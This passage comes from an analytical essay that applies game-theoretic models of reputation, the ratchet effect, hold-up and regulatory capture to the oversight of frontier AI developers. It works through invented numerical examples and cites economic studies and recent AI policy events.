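In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed why a patient player can benefit from a reputation for toughness. In an invented example, developers meet the regulator one after another, and each decides once whether to break its promise. At first they think there is only a 5% chance that the regulator is the kind that always responds strictly. As before, a developer breaks its promise only if it thinks a strict response is less than 44% likely.

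Each time developers think a strict response is unlikely enough to risk a violation, and the regulator responds strictly, they must more than double their estimate of the probability that it is always strict. The estimate rises from 5% to more than 11%, then more than 25%, then more than 56%. After at most three detected violations, no developer takes the risk. A patient regulator may therefore accept three hard fights in return for many quiet years, even if it isn't the kind that is always strict.

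This result assumes that opponents care only about their own encounter. But there are few frontier developers, and they expect to deal with the regulator again. A patient developer might break its promise several times to find out whether the regulator is bluffing, or to build its own reputation for resisting, so the regulator could have to stay tough for longer before it benefits.

### Estimating effective patience

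No one can observe a regulator's patience directly, but tenure, budgets and elections give an idea of how long it can expect to be around. If an official has a patience of 0.95 and a 60% chance of keeping the job after a change of government, effective patience just before the change is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If an election has only a 50% chance of changing the government, and the official's job is otherwise safe, the chance of keeping the job is 80% and effective patience is 0.76.

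Tenure works in a similar way. An agency head who stays for three years on average has about a two-in-three chance of still being there next year, if the risk of leaving is the same every year. At a patience of 0.95, that gives an effective patience of 0.63. If legislators also have to renew the agency's funding each year and do so nine times in ten, it falls to 0.57, as long as the two risks are unrelated. (These probabilities are invented, and an assessor would replace them with the agency's own history.)

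The value an official places on future benefits depends on how often the official risks losing the post. If an official's effective patience is 0.57 every year, a benefit of $1 a year starting next year is worth $1.33 today. If the official faces the 60% chance of keeping the post only once every four years, with no risk in between, the same benefit is worth $4.14 just before the change of government and $6.26 just after it. In the invented example, strict oversight was worthwhile only if $1 a year was worth at least $3. An assessor who applied 0.57 to every year would therefore dismiss a threat that the regulator would carry out.

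The agency may also be more patient than its head. If career staff keep cases going under a new head, the relevant risk is that the agency loses its powers or funding. If the agency starts cases that will outlast the current head's term, that is a good sign that staff will continue them. CAISI, which had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, faces both risks.

The same method works for developers. A developer with a patience of 0.95 and a 10% chance each year of leaving frontier AI has an effective patience of about 0.86, which is high enough to keep the promise in the testing example. If either side expects the relationship to end on a particular date, promises weaken well before then.

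### Patience does not choose the good outcome

According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any pattern of behaviour can last in a repeated game if the players are patient enough and each does better on average than it could guarantee itself alone.

In Scholz's example, the regulator can guarantee a pollution cut of 75 tons a year by always being strict, and the firm can limit its cost to $3 million a year by always evading. If both sides have a patience of 0.9, they can cooperate indefinitely, which cuts pollution by 100 tons a year and costs the firm $2 million. But they could also settle on letting the firm evade every third year. Pollution then falls by an average of only 83 tons a year, and the firm pays $1.67 million. The regulator accepts this because permanent conflict would reduce pollution even less.

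The regulator and the firm could just as well settle into a pattern where the firm complies every year and the regulator is needlessly strict every third year. The firm then pays $2.67 million a year on average, and pollution falls by 108 tons. They could also stay in conflict permanently. Patience alone doesn't determine which of the four outcomes they reach, and the same incentives could sustain a corrupt understanding.

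Bargaining can also have more than one predicted outcome when the two sides can affect each other's payoffs while they disagree. For example, a developer might withhold access to its models while the regulator opens investigations. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, add a game played during disagreement to Rubinstein's bargaining model. They find that sufficiently patient players can reach many outcomes, some of them wasteful, and may delay agreement even when both are rational and fully informed. The length of the delay depends on what each side gains or loses during the disagreement, and making both sides more patient does not shorten it.

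## When repeated dealing makes safety concessions dearer

A patient developer has a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to hide how little it gives up by making them. This leads to the ratchet effect, in which a party refuses to concede for little in return now because doing so would show that more can be asked of it later.

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in centrally planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980 for a planner that commits in advance to a method of revising targets. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole thought it more realistic to assume that the planner makes no commitment and changes the terms as it learns, which is also the position of most regulators.

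### What a low-cost developer asks for

Suppose a safety measure costs some developers $20 million a year and others $60 million, and the regulator cannot tell which kind a developer is. (These figures, and those in later examples, are invented.) The regulator offers relief in return for the measure, for instance by relaxing another rule. In a single deal, only a low-cost developer accepts relief worth $20 million.

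Now suppose one more round follows. If the low-cost developer accepts, the regulator knows its cost and will offer only $20 million again, which leaves no profit. If it refuses, the regulator assumes its cost is high and offers $60 million next time, for a profit of $40 million. At a patience of 0.9, the developer therefore wants 20 + 0.9 × 40 = $56 million to accept now.

With two more rounds, a low-cost developer that accepts gives up that profit twice, so it wants about $88 million. But a high-cost developer would also accept $88 million for a measure that costs it $60 million, then quit when the regulator offered $20 million the following year. The regulator can no longer use the offer to tell the two kinds apart.

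| Rounds still to come | Relief wanted at a patience of 0.5 | Relief wanted at a patience of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million |
| One | $40 million | $56 million |
| Two | $50 million | $88 million |
| No end | $60 million | $380 million |

If the relationship has no end, the method fails at any patience above 0.5. In the earlier testing example, the developer needed a patience of at least 0.8 to keep its promise. A developer that is patient enough to keep its promise may therefore not reveal what safety costs it.

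Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, find that when costs can take any value within a range, no scheme gets every firm to reveal its cost, even with only two rounds. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing in the first round and profits in the second, because the regulator overestimates its costs. If the possible costs lie close together, the regulator can do little better than set one target for nearly every firm, unless it uses a scheme too complicated to be practical. A uniform testing standard may therefore be a sensible answer to the ratchet effect, although it is hard on the least efficient firms.

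### What commitment is worth

Laffont and Tirole show that if the regulator could commit to its future terms, it would do best to offer the same terms in both rounds and ignore what it had learned.

Suppose the measure prevents $100 million of harm a year, relief costs the public as much as it is worth to the developer, and three in four developers are low-cost. A regulator committed to offering $20 million in each of two rounds expects a net benefit of $60 million a round, which is worth $114 million in total at a patience of 0.9. Without commitment, its best plan is to offer $56 million first and base its second offer on the developer's response. That plan is worth $96 million, less than the regulator would expect from dealing with a different developer in each round.

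Being more patient would hardly reduce the regulator's loss from being unable to commit, which would be $20 million at a patience of 0.6 and $18 million at 0.9. A more patient regulator values the information more, but it still has to pay for it.

The commitment is also hard to keep. When a developer turns down $20 million, the regulator learns that the measure would cost that developer $60 million. Paying $60 million to prevent $100 million of harm would benefit the public, but the regulator has to refuse, because otherwise low-cost developers would start turning down $20 million too.

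Laffont and Tirole give two reasons to expect such commitments to fail. An administration cannot bind its successors, and nobody can write a contract for tasks or technologies that are impossible to describe in advance. Both are serious difficulties for AI, where the regulator would have to promise now how it will treat models not yet built.

Much longer relationships do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study an employer and a worker who may deal with each other forever. If both are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be highly productive, the employer offers the same contract however productive the worker is. A regulator that thinks low-cost developers are rare might likewise offer every developer the terms a high-cost developer would require.

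### Renewed demands after an investment

Money a developer has already spent can also make it more vulnerable to further demands. In 1966, after Gulf Oil had invested $200 million in South Korea, the governing party asked it for $1 million towards an election campaign, and four years later for $10 million. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (Choi and Thum, 1998) uses this case to introduce a model of hold-up, in which an official sells firms a licence and then demands more once they have paid their set-up costs.

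In a simple example, the least profitable firm that enters the market pays $30 million to set up and then earns $100 million a year for two years. In the second year the official demands the whole $100 million, because the firm can no longer recover its set-up costs by leaving. The firm expects this, so it enters only if the first demand is no more than $70 million. A modest first demand may therefore be a sign that larger ones will follow.

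When every firm has to use the same technology, the official's opportunism does not reduce the number of firms that enter, because the discount on the first demand makes up for it. The opportunism does damage when firms can choose how much to invest, because they then adopt what Choi and Thum call a "fly-by-night" strategy and invest too little in things they would lose by leaving. The official's later demands also become unpredictable. If firms could count on a low demand, they would invest more and the official would gain by raising it, while if they could count on a high demand, they would stay flexible and the official would gain by lowering it.

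A regulator acting in the public interest could cause similar damage. If it responds to every completed safety investment with a further demand, a developer may prefer to hire outside testers for one model at a time instead of building a permanent testing laboratory, even if the laboratory would test the models better.

Replacing the official between rounds doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Bribery, hold-up, and bureaucratic structure* (Bennett and Rablen, 2021) reports that Choi and Thum, in a later paper, compared keeping the same official with appointing a new one and found that neither was clearly better.

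### What truck drivers paid in Aceh

Hold-up is hard to observe because few people keep records of illegal payments. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) sent local surveyors with Indonesian truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh. The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. Drivers paid about $40 per trip, or 13% of the cost of the trip. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint payments.

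Checkpoints near the end of a journey collected more than those near the start, as the theory of hold-up predicts. Suppose a delivery is worth $100 to the driver and each officer can bargain for half of the remaining value. The officer at the last checkpoint gets $50. At the checkpoint before it, the driver already expects to lose that $50, so only $50 is left to bargain over and the officer gets $25. Because the trucks travelled in both directions, Olken and Barron could separate the effect of a checkpoint's position in the journey from the effect of its location.

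The surveyors were also there when the government withdrew more than 30,000 police and soldiers from Aceh under a peace agreement. On one of the two roads studied, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 per trip to between two and three. No troops left the neighbouring province of North Sumatra, but officers there began charging more. Olken and Barron estimate that for every 10% fall in the expected number of checkpoints on the whole route, the average payment in North Sumatra rose by between 5% and 8%.

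If that relationship held for larger changes and along the whole road, halving the number of checkpoints would reduce a driver's total payments by only 12% to 27%. AI developers also deal with several authorities before reaching the market, so if a developer gets Congress to override state laws, the remaining regulators might ask for more. The comparison applies only to regulators that can stop a release, as the European Commission now can. It is also imperfect because the Aceh officers were seeking money for themselves.

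The study also gives a reason to distrust companies' claims about the cost of regulation. Drivers interviewed after their trips reported paying more than twice as much as surveyors observed on other trips at about the same time. Olken and Barron suspected that drivers might exaggerate to get more money from their employers. A developer bargaining for regulatory relief has a similar motive to exaggerate its costs.

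### Buying a waiver or changing the law

A firm that expects to face the same demand every year can try to change the rule itself. In Harstad and Svensson's *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (2011), firms can comply with a rule, bribe an official to bend it or lobby the government to relax it. In an earlier version, *Bribes, Lobbying and Development*, the main difference between lobbying and bribery is that a changed rule is more permanent, whereas an official can hardly promise not to ask for another bribe.

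The developer faces the same choice if it obtains its waiver legally, in exchange for political support or a voluntary safety measure. Suppose a waiver costs $30 million a year and getting the law changed permanently costs $250 million. At a patience of 0.9, an endless series of waivers costs 30/(1 − 0.9) = $300 million in today's terms, so changing the law is cheaper. At a patience of 0.8, the waivers cost $150 million, and the developer keeps renewing them. The break-even patience is 0.88.

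If the developer expects the price of waivers to rise by 5% a year, the bill at a patience of 0.9 increases from $300 million to about $545 million. But if there is a 10% chance each year that legislators will restore the rule, the new law saves only about $158 million in waivers, so it is no longer worth $250 million.

A regulator that grants waivers in return for safety measures therefore has to limit what those measures cost the developer. If the developer's patience is 0.9, getting rid of the rule is cheaper for it than meeting any demand above $25 million a year. At 0.8, the limit is $50 million. Pressing a patient developer is riskier in this respect, because a smaller demand can lose the regulator both the yearly safety measures and the rule.

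Harstad and Svensson use their model to explain why bribery seems relatively more common in poor countries and lobbying in rich ones. Hold-up discourages firms from investing, so they may never grow enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Tough penalties for corruption make firms more likely to lobby, but also increase the bribes that are still paid, according to The Journalist's Resource. *Lobbyism or bribery* calls the contrast between poor and rich countries an oversimplification, because lobbying in poor countries is more widespread than scholars have assumed. That objection is about where each method is common, and doesn't affect the comparison between a yearly payment and a lasting change.

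### Anthropic's pause pledge

The ratchet effect may appear in AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks, which set out what a company will test for and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, including a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. A new version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include the pledge.

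The order of events fits the ratchet effect. The companies showed which promises they could accept, legislators made the practice compulsory, and Anthropic then promised less. The law also gives developers a new reason to be cautious, because breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine as well as bad publicity. But Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with the California law, so it could probably have kept the pledge in its voluntary policy without much legal risk.

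Competition explains the change better than fear of regulators does. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer worried only about regulators would not need that condition. Suppose a pause costs a developer $20 million if its rivals pause too, but $200 million if they carry on and take its customers. The pledge to pause becomes ten times as expensive when rivals catch up, even if regulators have learned nothing about the developer's costs.

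Anthropic's support for Public First and its campaign for stricter oversight is also hard to reconcile with a strong fear of the ratchet. In the two-round example, the regulator's next demand falls only on the developer that revealed its cost, but a law also applies to that developer's competitors, and a company that can comply cheaply may gain from that.

Other buyers and employers can weaken the ratchet too. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, trace the ratchet effect to the state's position as the only employer of managers. Once a sizeable private sector competes for them, managers want a reputation for being good at their jobs. An AI company whose customers value safety may likewise gain more from showing that it is good at safety than it loses in later bargaining with regulators.

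The remedy for the lost pledge depends on what caused the loss. If it was the ratchet, a believable promise not to demand more should bring the pledge back. If it was competition, that promise would achieve little, and a rule that made all developers pause under the same conditions should work much better.

This doesn't rule out a ratchet elsewhere. A ratchet would mainly deter companies from making promises, and promises never made leave no public trace. An assessor with access to a developer's internal records could check whether the developer consistently tests more strictly than it has publicly promised. A large gap would suggest that the developer is hiding how much it could concede, although it might just want a margin for error.

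### Fixed terms, review dates and safe harbours

A regulator can reduce the ratchet effect by making agreements that last several years. In the invented example, yearly bargaining with one more round to come raises the low-cost developer's price to $56 million. If the two sides instead negotiate two five-year agreements in succession, the developer has to wait five years to profit from hiding its cost. At a patience of 0.9 a year, a benefit five years away counts for only 0.59 of its value, so the developer's price in the first agreement falls to about $44 million a year. With a third agreement to follow, it would want about $58 million a year, which a high-cost developer would still refuse.

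The drawback of committing is that the measure may become outdated. The regulator that gained $18 million by committing to two rounds at $20 million might have to provide the relief in the second year even if new models had made the measure useless. Committing would still be worthwhile if the chance of the measure becoming useless were below about 57%. An AI developer may release several models in a year, so the chance could easily be higher for a detailed testing method. A fixed term is better suited to duties that become outdated slowly, such as giving evaluators access before release.

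When a rule has a review date, both sides know when bargaining will reopen, which makes it easier for a regulator to resist calls for earlier changes. But the developer has most reason to hide its costs just before the review, and both supporters and opponents of the rule can save their lobbying money for that moment. The regulator will also want an exception that lets it act early after a serious accident. If any new test result can trigger that exception, the developer will be bargaining every year again.

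A safe harbour protects a developer from certain penalties or demands if it meets a stated standard or discloses certain information. For example, a law could forbid the regulator from fining a developer on the basis of test results that the developer shared voluntarily. The developer can then reveal more without risking a fine for what it discloses. The public loses out if the results show a breach that deserved a fine, because the regulator cannot use them to impose one. A developer might also disclose a problem mainly to gain immunity.

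Legislators can limit that drawback by protecting the developer only from fines and leaving the regulator free to stop a dangerous release. But a delayed release may cost a developer far more than a fine, so it would still have reason to withhold the most alarming results, and the regulator would need its own tests to find them. A safe harbour written into law also lasts until legislators repeal it, whereas a new agency head can withdraw an informal assurance in a day.

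## Testing whether regulator and developer have reason to collude

A regulator that knows a developer well can do it secret favours. Legislators rarely see test results themselves, so they depend on what the regulator tells them. If a bad result would lead legislators to restrict a model, the developer gains when the regulator hides that result.

Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986 for organisations in general, and he and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied it to regulation in 1991. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the political principal can be entirely public-spirited and still make a bad decision, because someone else controls the information. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010), in *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation*, call this the capture of information. In the menu auctions described earlier, an interest group instead pays the decision-maker directly.

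### The price of an honest report

In the model, a political principal oversees a regulator, which oversees a firm. The regulator sometimes obtains proof that the firm's costs are low, and the principal would allow the firm less money if it saw that proof. If the regulator hides it, the firm keeps the extra money and can share it with the regulator.

Hiding a dangerous test result works the same way. Suppose there is an even chance each year that the regulator's tests find a dangerous capability. If the regulator reports it, the principal restricts the model for that year, which costs the developer $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm. Hiding the result is therefore worth $100 million to the developer. Suppose also that half of any favour disappears on the way, because secret payments need intermediaries and a favour in kind is worth less than cash. (These figures and the dollar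 amounts in later examples are invented.)

The developer can then give the regulator at most $50 million of benefit. The regulator has no reason to collude if

value of honesty to the regulator ≥ share of a favour that arrives × developer's gain from hiding.

One remedy is to raise the value of honesty to $50 million, for example with a bonus for every dangerous result that the regulator reports. This would cost an average of $25 million a year. Society loses only part of that, since the regulator receives the money. If raising a dollar in tax causes 30 cents of economic damage, the loss is $7.5 million a year, which is small compared with the harm avoided.

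No legislature would pay officials $50 million for a test report. The threat of punishment adds little, since a 10% chance of losing a career worth $5 million is an expected loss of only $500,000. A bonus also gives the regulator a financial motive to find fault with the developer. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, warn that an official who could forge evidence might use it to extort money from the firm. They would require objective evidence that other experts or a court could review.

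The other remedy is to make the restriction depend less on the regulator's report. If a dangerous result led to only half the restriction, hiding it would be worth $50 million and honesty would need to be worth only $25 million. But the public would lose $100 million of net benefit each time the tests found a danger. The principal could also restrict the model every year, regardless of the test results. Nobody would then pay to change a report, but the developer would bear the $100 million cost in safe years too, an average waste of $50 million a year. Legislators who don't trust a regulator may still prefer this rigid rule.

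Anti-corruption enforcement helps prevent collusion by making favours harder to deliver. If only a tenth of a favour's value reached the regulator, staying honest would need to be worth $10 million to them.

An assessor can apply the same condition to a real report by estimating how much the developer would gain from a different conclusion and how much of that gain could reach the report's writers. Collusion is possible only if the writers can hide the evidence. The calculation is also worth doing for the developer's opponents. Laffont and Tirole considered environmental groups that want to suppress information, and a safety group might likewise gain if the regulator hid reassuring results.

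A developer that cannot win over the regulator may lobby the politicians above it. Estache and Wren-Lewis cite work by Holburn and Vanden Bergh showing that firms sometimes do best to influence the authorities above an agency, who then put pressure on the agency. An honest testing office therefore offers limited protection if the developer can persuade the politicians who control the office's budget.

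### When repetition replaces a contract

The standard model assumes that regulator and developer will keep their hidden bargain, although no court would enforce it. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, explains how repeated dealing can replace an enforceable contract, since each side keeps its word in order to get more favours later.

Suppose the same official stays in charge of testing, hides a dangerous result and expects the developer's favour afterwards. If the developer doesn't deliver, the official reports honestly from then on. Let S be what the developer gains from each hidden result, F the cost of the favour, p the yearly chance of a dangerous result and d the developer's patience. The developer delivers if

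F ≤ p(S − F) × d/(1 − d).

The largest favour the official can believe in is therefore dpS/(1 − d + dp). The table uses invented values of $100 million for S and one half for p. Its last column refers to the earlier example, in which a developer could save $20 million by skipping promised tests and had an even chance of being caught.

| Developer's patience | Largest believable favour | What honesty must be worth to the official | Does the developer keep its testing promise? |
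|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | No |
| 0.5 | $33 million | $17 million | No |
| 0.8 | $67 million | $33 million | Only just |
| 0.9 | $82 million | $41 million | Yes |

The folk theorem implies that the patience that makes a developer keep its safety promises also makes its secret promises to the regulator more believable. If an enforceable contract backed those secret promises, honesty would have to be worth $50 million to prevent collusion. At a patience of 0.9, repeated dealings have most of the effect that such a contract would have.

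Better detection is a safer way to get developers to keep their promises, because it also works on less patient developers. At a patience of 0.7, honesty has to be worth only about $27 million.

The official's patience matters if the developer pays first, because the official can take the favour and still report honestly. An official with a patience of 0.9 who is sure to stay will keep the deal unless honesty is worth at least $41 million. With only an even chance of staying, that threshold falls to about $15 million, so the developer has much less reason to pay in advance. Short tenure therefore makes collusion harder, but it also makes a threat of strict oversight less credible, because the official in the earlier example needed a patience of 0.75 to carry it out.

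The principal's patience affects when it limits the regulator's discretion. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, the principal in Martimort's model can commit to future regulatory decisions but not to future payments to the regulator. If the principal in the example announces that from next year a dangerous result will lead to only half the restriction, the developer has less to gain from future collusion and can credibly promise only $41 million this year instead of $82 million. Honesty then has to be worth only about $20 million to the regulator this year, even though $100 million still depends on this year's report.

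Limiting an agency's discretion in its fifth year lowers the cost of keeping it honest in the first four, but a limit in the first year has no such benefit. The principal therefore has a reason to give a new agency plenty of discretion and plan tighter rules for later. An impatient principal has even more reason to do this, because the savings come early and the damage comes later, perhaps under another government. De Chiara and Schwarz report that regulatory decisions in Martimort's model move further from the efficient ones over time.

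In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a similar life cycle, in which agencies start out zealous and end up protecting the industry they regulate. Growing trust between officials and developers could also produce this pattern. A new official and a developer don't know whether the other will keep a favour secret, and each favour that stays secret makes the next one safer.

An ageing agency that seldom acts on alarming findings may be colluding, or legislators may have imposed rigid rules on it to prevent collusion. Rigid rules should make the agency unresponsive in every case, whereas collusion should make it lenient mainly when its report matters most to a developer.

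### Regulators who outlast governments

Giving a regulator secure tenure protects it from politicians but gives a developer more time to build a relationship with it. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2007), in *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator*, compare an independent regulator, who stays whoever wins the election, with one whom each new government replaces. A firm can bargain with the independent regulator even before the election.

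Independence makes favours to a regulator more efficient if large favours are easier to detect than small ones. Suppose that two parties are equally likely to win an election, and that the regulator's report is worth $100 million to a developer if the first party wins and nothing if the second does. A $100 million favour loses half its value in the transfer, while a $50 million favour loses a quarter. A regulator who takes office only if the first party wins can receive $50 million of benefit, or $25 million on average across both outcomes. An independent regulator, who stays in office whichever party wins, can agree in advance to a $50 million favour in either case. This costs the developer the same on average but gives the regulator $37.5 million, so honest reporting has to be worth 50% more to the regulator to prevent collusion.

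Faure-Grimaud and Martimort still find that independence raises welfare on average, because it prevents large policy swings after elections. Their example of independence is the European Commission's merger unit, which in 1991 recommended blocking a takeover of the aircraft maker De Havilland despite heavy criticism from the French and Italian governments. They add that other critics complained of the unit's secrecy and lax enforcement, which could be signs of capture.

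Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) point out in *Regulatory Inertia* that a government may also want an independent regulator to restrict its successors. Independence should help less where the main parties want similar AI policies, because there is less instability to prevent, but it still increases the risk of capture.

### Why a job can work better than a bribe

In the "revolving door", officials leave an agency to work for firms they used to regulate, or move the other way. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, each official makes one report and then leaves, and secret bribes don't work. If the firm promises to pay after the report, it can break its promise without consequences, because the next official will never know. If it pays beforehand, the official can keep the money and report honestly.

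A well-paid job is visible to everyone, so later officials can see that the firm rewarded a lenient predecessor. If the firm wants them to be lenient too, it has a reason to keep offering such jobs. Nobody has to discuss a bargain, so investigators may find no evidence of one. The firm can also say that it hired the official for expertise, which may be true. This works only if outsiders have some idea of the pay, but a job title is often enough. De Chiara and Schwarz add that if the authorities ignored visible signs of bribery, such as an official's expensive car, a firm would choose conspicuous bribes so that later officials would notice them.

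Banning all officials from later working in the industry would prevent these rewards but waste the officials' expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban that lets only officials who report evidence against the firm work in the industry later, so that a developer cannot use a job to reward silence.

The table compares welfare per round under each policy, using the paper's illustrative numbers. A project earns the firm 20, and the half of projects that are unsafe each cause damage of 30. One in five officials who find evidence can hide it, at a personal cost of 0.5. If the firm's patience is 0.9, it could credibly promise a lenient official up to about 2.8 more than other employers would pay. The table also assumes that each unit paid as a bonus costs society one extra unit.

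| Policy | Welfare if an official's expertise is worth 1 to the firm | Welfare if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open and tolerate capture | 9.95 | 11.95 |
| Leave the door open and pay a bonus for bad evidence | 9.84 | 11.84 |
| Ban all moves | 10 | 10 |
| Ban moves only after a favourable report | 10.5 | 11.5 |

The conditional ban is always better than the complete ban in this model, but when expertise is worth 3, tolerating capture is best, because excluding half of the officials loses more value than the occasional hidden danger does. If an unsafe project caused damage of 38 instead of 30, tolerating capture would yield only 11.15, and the bonus would be best. The case for tolerating capture therefore looks weak for dangerous AI models.

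A conditional ban also treats some honest officials harshly, since an official who tests a safe model has nothing bad to report. The firm may invest too little in safety, because an unfavourable report would let it hire the official. Many reports on AI models would be hard to classify. An evaluator might find strong safeguards against biological misuse and weak ones against hacking, so legislators would have to decide in advance which findings counted as favourable.

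De Chiara and Schwarz suggest limiting the ban to cases where an official's action clearly benefited a private party. The United States already has a temporary ban of this kind for procurement officials, who cannot take pay from a contractor after awarding it a contract above a set value. An effective ban would also have to cover law firms, think tanks and consultancies that could pass on the reward. If the official makes several reports, De Chiara and Schwarz would make the ban depend on the early ones. Otherwise the firm could win leniency at the start and still hire the official after a harsh final report.

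A milder restriction is a cooling-off period, which only delays the move. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* combines it with higher public pay to make capture unprofitable. Delay alone may not deter patient people much. At a patience of 0.9 per year, a two-year wait reduces the value of a future reward by only 19%. The wait could still discourage an AI evaluator whose technical knowledge would be out of date after two years, but the developer would then also gain less useful expertise.

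### What job moves can and cannot reveal

In the best-known test of the revolving door, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) followed the careers of American patent examiners and compared their decisions on applications from different law firms over 15 years. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, the examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The difference was significantly smaller when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely. Later inventors also cited the patents granted to these firms much less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

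The recession result is especially useful because a weak job market should not have changed examiners' decisions much if they had favoured certain firms only because they knew those firms' work well. But citations are an imperfect measure of a patent's quality, and the comparison cannot prove what any individual examiner intended.

The prospect of a private job can also make officials work harder. De Chiara and Schwarz cite DeHaan and colleagues, who found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had tended to enforce slightly more aggressively, except for those who went to firms in Washington. In Brazil, Barbosa and Straub found that health officials who later joined suppliers had bought products at lower prices, but officials who had come from a supplier bought more from it, at higher prices.

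People have moved in both directions between AI developers and oversight bodies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Collin Burns, briefly CAISI's director, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung moved there from OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the institute opened, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025.

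These moves do not show why anyone changed jobs or whether the move affected a decision. Oversight bodies need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for developers. Repeating the patent study would be impractical because CAISI had completed only a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, whereas at least six law firms in the patent data each filed more than 10,000 applications. An assessor could instead check whether officials stepped back from decisions about a former or prospective employer, and whether colleagues without such ties reached the same conclusions from the same evidence.

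### Rotating staff

Moving officials between cases breaks up the relationships that secret favours depend on. Klaus Abbink tested this in a 2004 laboratory experiment. Participants playing firms could offer money to participants playing officials, who could then make a decision that helped the firm but cost other participants money. Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for 30 rounds with pairs that he reshuffled after every round. Reshuffling reduced the average bribe by almost half and the number of harmful decisions due to bribery by about two-thirds.

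Some bribery continued between near-strangers, who had little to gain from future favours. People may return a favour because it seems decent, a motive the repeated-game models leave out. The experiment may also omit much of what makes real collusion attractive or frightening, such as large sums of money, career prospects and the risk of prison.

Rotation could weaken honest cooperation too, since a new evaluator has to learn how a developer works and whether it keeps its promises. Good records reduce that loss because the new evaluator can look up whether the developer passed its tests, while a corrupt official is unlikely to record favours owed. An agency can therefore rotate its staff and still use a developer's record to decide how strictly to treat it.

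Small teams will find rotation difficult. The European unit with 36 staff may have only one or two people who can run a particular test. Rotation also does little about the revolving door, because even officials in their first week can see which of their predecessors got good jobs.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a firm for future work has a reason to please it, even without a bribe. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013.

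They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the plants received all the changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of central payment from those of the rechecks.

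Each company under the White House accord agreed to hire its own auditors, which puts them in much the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old system. Audit laws could instead require developers to pay into a central fund that chooses the auditor and sets the fee, but someone would still need to check the auditor's work. This is harder with AI than with smoke, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack if one team is better at getting the model to perform. An inaccurate audit would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty.

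### A third party at the table

In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", in which a public interest group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in its negotiations with the firm and can bring the same legal actions as the regulator. If the regulator ignores a violation, the group can act instead.

Collusion is now more expensive because the developer has to silence both the regulator and the safety group. In the invented example, the developer has $100 million to spend on hiding a result, and half the value of any favour is still lost before it reaches the recipient. Honesty therefore has to be worth only $25 million to each party, compared with $50 million for a regulator acting alone. The total is the same, but a safety group may already value honesty highly because of its mission and its donors, so taxpayers need not provide its share of the reward.

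However, the developer can capture the group as well, by funding it, hiring its staff or threatening to withdraw informal access. Public First Action, for example, got half its money from Anthropic. A group in that position would risk much of its funding by accusing its largest donor, though this is no evidence that Public First Action would hide anything for Anthropic.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that becomes too friendly with the industry can lose its seat. This requires rivals with enough expertise to notice the problem and someone independent to choose between them. A captured regulator would probably choose a compliant group.

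AI testing adds a security problem, because details of how a model carries out cyberattacks could help attackers. Legislators could limit full access to these details to a few vetted experts from different groups, but a small number of experts is easier to capture. A group that opposes every compromise could sue whenever the regulator is flexible, which would destroy the cooperation in Scholz's pollution example. One way to reduce that risk is to let the group challenge hidden evidence and broken promises in court, but not every lenient decision.

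## Looking for capture that involves no payment

A regulator can favour a developer without receiving anything in return. It may do so because it relies on the developer's evidence, shares its outlook or fears its reaction. An assessor who looks only at lobbying reports, gifts and officials' later jobs will miss these influences.

### When the regulator passes on the developer's evidence

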